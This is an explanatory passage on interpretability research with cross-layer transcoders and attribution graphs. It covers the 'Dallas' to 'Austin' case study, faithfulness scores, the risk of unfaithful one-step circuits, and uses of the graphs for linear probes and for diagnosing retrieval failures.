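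In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace neurons with learned features and trace the connections between the features. Each feature can write to many layers, which removes much of the repetition that the residual stream causes.

### From neurons to transcoder features

The sparse autoencoders described earlier show what a vector contains, but not how the model calculated it. A researcher tracing one feature's effect on another through a feed-forward layer still has to account for the layer's activation function, whose response to one feature depends on all the others.

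A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the layer's output from its input. Each feature measures how strongly the residual stream matches one direction. If the match exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and writes its own vector in proportion to the match. The threshold inside each feature is the only non-linear step, and the connections between features can be linear.

An ordinary transcoder writes to the output of one layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream that enters the feed-forward block of layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

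$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU applies the threshold. The prediction for layer 9, for example, is the sum of what features at layers 1 to 9 write there, and each pair of layers has its own set of output vectors. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

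Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 21.7 per cent.

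### Collapsing repeated features

In many models, the growing residual stream dilutes early contributions, so the model has to write information again to keep it prominent. Transcoders trained separately for each layer learn a new feature for each repetition, and all these features appear in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the research model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. Between the two graphs they compare for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing feature can interrupt them.

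But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The shorter graph hides this interaction. If the same interaction occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder has removed a real part of the computation along with the repetition.

### Building an attribution graph

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model and trace connections through it:

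1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation scales and feed-forward outputs.
2. Replace each feed-forward output with the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference between the two as a constant. Each of these corrections becomes an error node, which sends edges to later nodes but receives none.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
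4. Calculate the direct effect of every token embedding, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the likely output tokens.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

After step 3, the local model's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match by supplying whatever the features miss, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

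The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\; J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up every route from layer $\ell$ to the target through residual connections and frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature.

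Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes a vector to the stream at each of three layers before a "Texas" feature reads it. If the three vectors, carried along those routes, have dot products of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 with the Texas direction, the edge's weight is 2 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2. The weights of all the edges into a target add up to its input before the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, for the same kind of graph, that one backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it.

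Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the shares entering each node sum to 1. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Like attention rollout, this adds up all the routes and has difficulty with opposing contributions. If one edge adds 3 to a feature's input and another subtracts 2, they get shares of 60 and 40 per cent, although the second works against the first. Each edge keeps its sign, but a feature's overall influence doesn't show whether it helped or hindered the output.

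The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand according to what they seem to represent.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or used a memorised association between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both in the model's attribution graph for this prompt.

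One path starts at the token "Dallas", whose features activate a group of features for Texas. The Texas features then support a group that promotes the output "Austin". A second path starts at "capital" and activates features that promote naming a capital, which also support "Austin". The two paths combine the state with the kind of answer required. There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the Texas features.

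Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the feature groups in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step matters, because changing the state features should not have produced another state's capital if the model had used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

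However, the interventions did more than delete features, because researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting them to zero leaves the rest in place.

### How much the features explain

Without error corrections or frozen values, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced that model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of test prompts. This figure doesn't apply to all text, because the test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence. The test is also demanding, because small reconstruction errors can build up from layer to layer.

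The error corrections remove this gap on a single prompt, so researchers instead measure how much of the graph depends on those corrections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output through non-error nodes only. The completeness score allows partial credit by measuring the share of important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors.

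Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone".

| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer graph, 39 per cent of the influence therefore starts at error nodes and can't be traced back to the prompt. The completeness scores are almost equal, so most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from explained sources, a two-step path retains 64 per cent and a four-step path only 41 per cent. So a transcoder can raise its replacement score by skipping steps, whether or not the original model skips them.

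The score also depends on how many features may be active. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four designs over 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score because it used 452 features per token, while the best design used 360.

Errors can hide what a researcher wants to know. When Haiku refused a request in scrambled capital letters for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

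### Which interventions test the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original and replacement models and compared the models' internal responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The responses diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size, perhaps because the replacement model's normalisation scales stay frozen.

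Some intervention results agree with the graph by construction. Because cross-layer features write to several layers, the researchers fix the changed feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer and recompute only what follows. If attention is also frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another within that range is the same linear calculation that produced the edge. A meaningful test must measure indirect effects, such as whether suppressing Dallas features changes the answer through Texas features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

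Ameisen and colleagues also tended to choose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect. Their case studies therefore support the general direction of the paths more than the exact size of any edge.

### What frozen attention leaves out

One feature influences another through residual connections and through attention. The residual part is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, apart from normalisation. The attention part also depends on where the heads attended on that prompt, so the edge between two features can be strong on one prompt and absent on another.

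A graph built from only the fixed weights would apply to all prompts, but millions of features share the residual stream, and many have large weights between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that even some of the largest positive weights connected features never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

Attention heads carry information within the graph's edges rather than appearing as nodes, and one edge can combine many heads and chains of heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that more than forty heads carried one connection in a graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", while five were enough in a version of the model trained to use sparser attention.

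Like other methods that freeze attention, the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. On a multiple-choice question about the Second World War, for example, Ameisen and colleagues' graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" but didn't show why the model gave that answer rather than another.

The feature-pair method of Kamath and colleagues addresses this problem, but it uses autoencoder features instead of transcoder features. As a result, its edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the observed input.

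The graphs also omit features that stayed inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining a confident answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these "unable to answer" features would otherwise have been active. Comparing his name with the invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them, but a graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not.

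### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder learns from the original model's activations, not its weights, so it could reproduce the activations by a different calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also presented at ICML in 2026, demonstrates this in a small network with known weights.

The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and must detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in its second layer checks that both are true. A per-layer transcoder recovered these two steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network can't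 produce the answer when its second-layer neuron is removed, so the cross-layer transcoder's one-step explanation is wrong.

The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, their combined length is √9, or 3. If nine separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 9. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating new features at the layers where the model does the computation.

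The evidence from language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a cross-layer transcoder often activated more than three times as many features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. But a cross-layer transcoder that correctly merged repeated features would also move activity to early layers, so we can't tell from the imbalance how many real steps the transcoder skipped.

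Their most specific case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling", and the same features affected its predictions on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text. The interventions show that the verb features can affect the prediction, but the researchers say they don't know which graph is closer to the model's mechanism.

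Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They hoped that varied training data and the need to match every layer's output would keep the mechanisms similar, and they used interventions to check. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) similarly argues that transcoders in general have less freedom to diverge from the original if they must match it after every step. This constraint can fail for cross-layer transcoders, since the one for the network with four inputs matched both layers and still skipped a step.

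Olah also found the problem in a transcoder for a single layer. The layer calculated absolute values, and one input appeared repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the original layer treated it like any other. The special feature disappeared when the transcoder was also trained to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in the input. Olah describes these results as preliminary.

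For cross-layer transcoders, the critics suggested penalising the vector for each layer separately, or limiting how many layers a feature can write to, but they hadn't tested either remedy. A commenter who had tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how features were distributed across layers. Another commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts the wrong behaviour on new inputs. The critics replied that two mechanisms could produce the same behaviour even on new inputs, and that the purpose of the graph is to learn which one the model uses.

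*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs tests only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer. This is a fair criticism of the 50 per cent figure, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the models' internal states responded to perturbations. In those tests, larger transcoders were slightly less faithful even though they reconstructed activations better, which is another reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also argues that a replacement should reproduce the original's response to perturbations, and treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction only.

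### Linear probes and failed retrieval

Researchers can now build these graphs for open models with software such as *circuit-tracer*. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use graphs to trace the score of a linear probe instead of an output token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the residual stream $x$. Its score is $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction.

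Ending a graph at a probe score instead of a predicted token can reveal concepts that the model recognises but doesn't express. For example, a model might read a toxic quotation in a harassment report and correctly predict the neutral word "removed". A graph for "removed" wouldn't necessarily show how the model recognised the toxicity. Palit and colleagues keep the usual edges between transcoder features and change only the endpoint. Since a probe score is linear in the residual stream, the new endpoint needs no further approximation.

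They built both kinds of graph for each prompt and removed either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both. The table gives the probe scores and the percentage of prompts on which Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
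| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The two sets of features have clearly different effects for toxicity, but the separation is weaker for truthfulness. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe left the probe's score essentially unchanged. The comparison also has no control that removes an equal number of random features, so it doesn't show how much of the token's fragility is specific to the chosen features.

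Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of its graphs, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual accuracy. More accurate probes tended to have graphs with a few dominant nodes. The graphs are therefore useful for diagnosis, but their shape could predict accuracy even if some edges were wrong.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, use attribution graphs to study wrong answers from a model that receives retrieved documents along with a question. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question-answering datasets. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, with influence spread over more nodes. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, while wrong answers relied more on early ones. Qwen 3 8B showed similar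 structural differences.

Their edges differ in meaning from those in the original graphs. Each edge is the sum of the connections between features at two tokens, calculated with attention and normalisation frozen. Summing hides which features carried the influence, and contributions with opposite signs could cancel. The paper also defines the nodes in two ways, first as a token at one layer and later as a token across layers. Under the second definition, a longer path means that information passed through more tokens, not necessarily that the model performed more steps of reasoning.

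Path length also depends on the transcoder, as the Copenhagen example shows, so a deeper graph doesn't necessarily mean deeper computation in the model. Frozen attention is a particular limitation here because the graph can't show why the model attended to a misleading passage.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless used the graphs' structure to detect wrong answers, and corrected some of them by strengthening the question's influence during generation. The corrections suggest that the graphs capture something relevant to the failures, even if their paths don't correspond to individual reasoning steps.

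*DifFRACT* (2026) tests individual connections more directly, in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. It removes one feature at a time from the original model and compares the effect on a later feature with the influence calculated from the graph. The agreement was similar to what Ameisen and colleagues found for language, although the tests weren't identical and the 86 target features came from selected case studies. These graphs used per-layer transcoders, so a graph can usefully predict the effects of interventions without features that write across layers.
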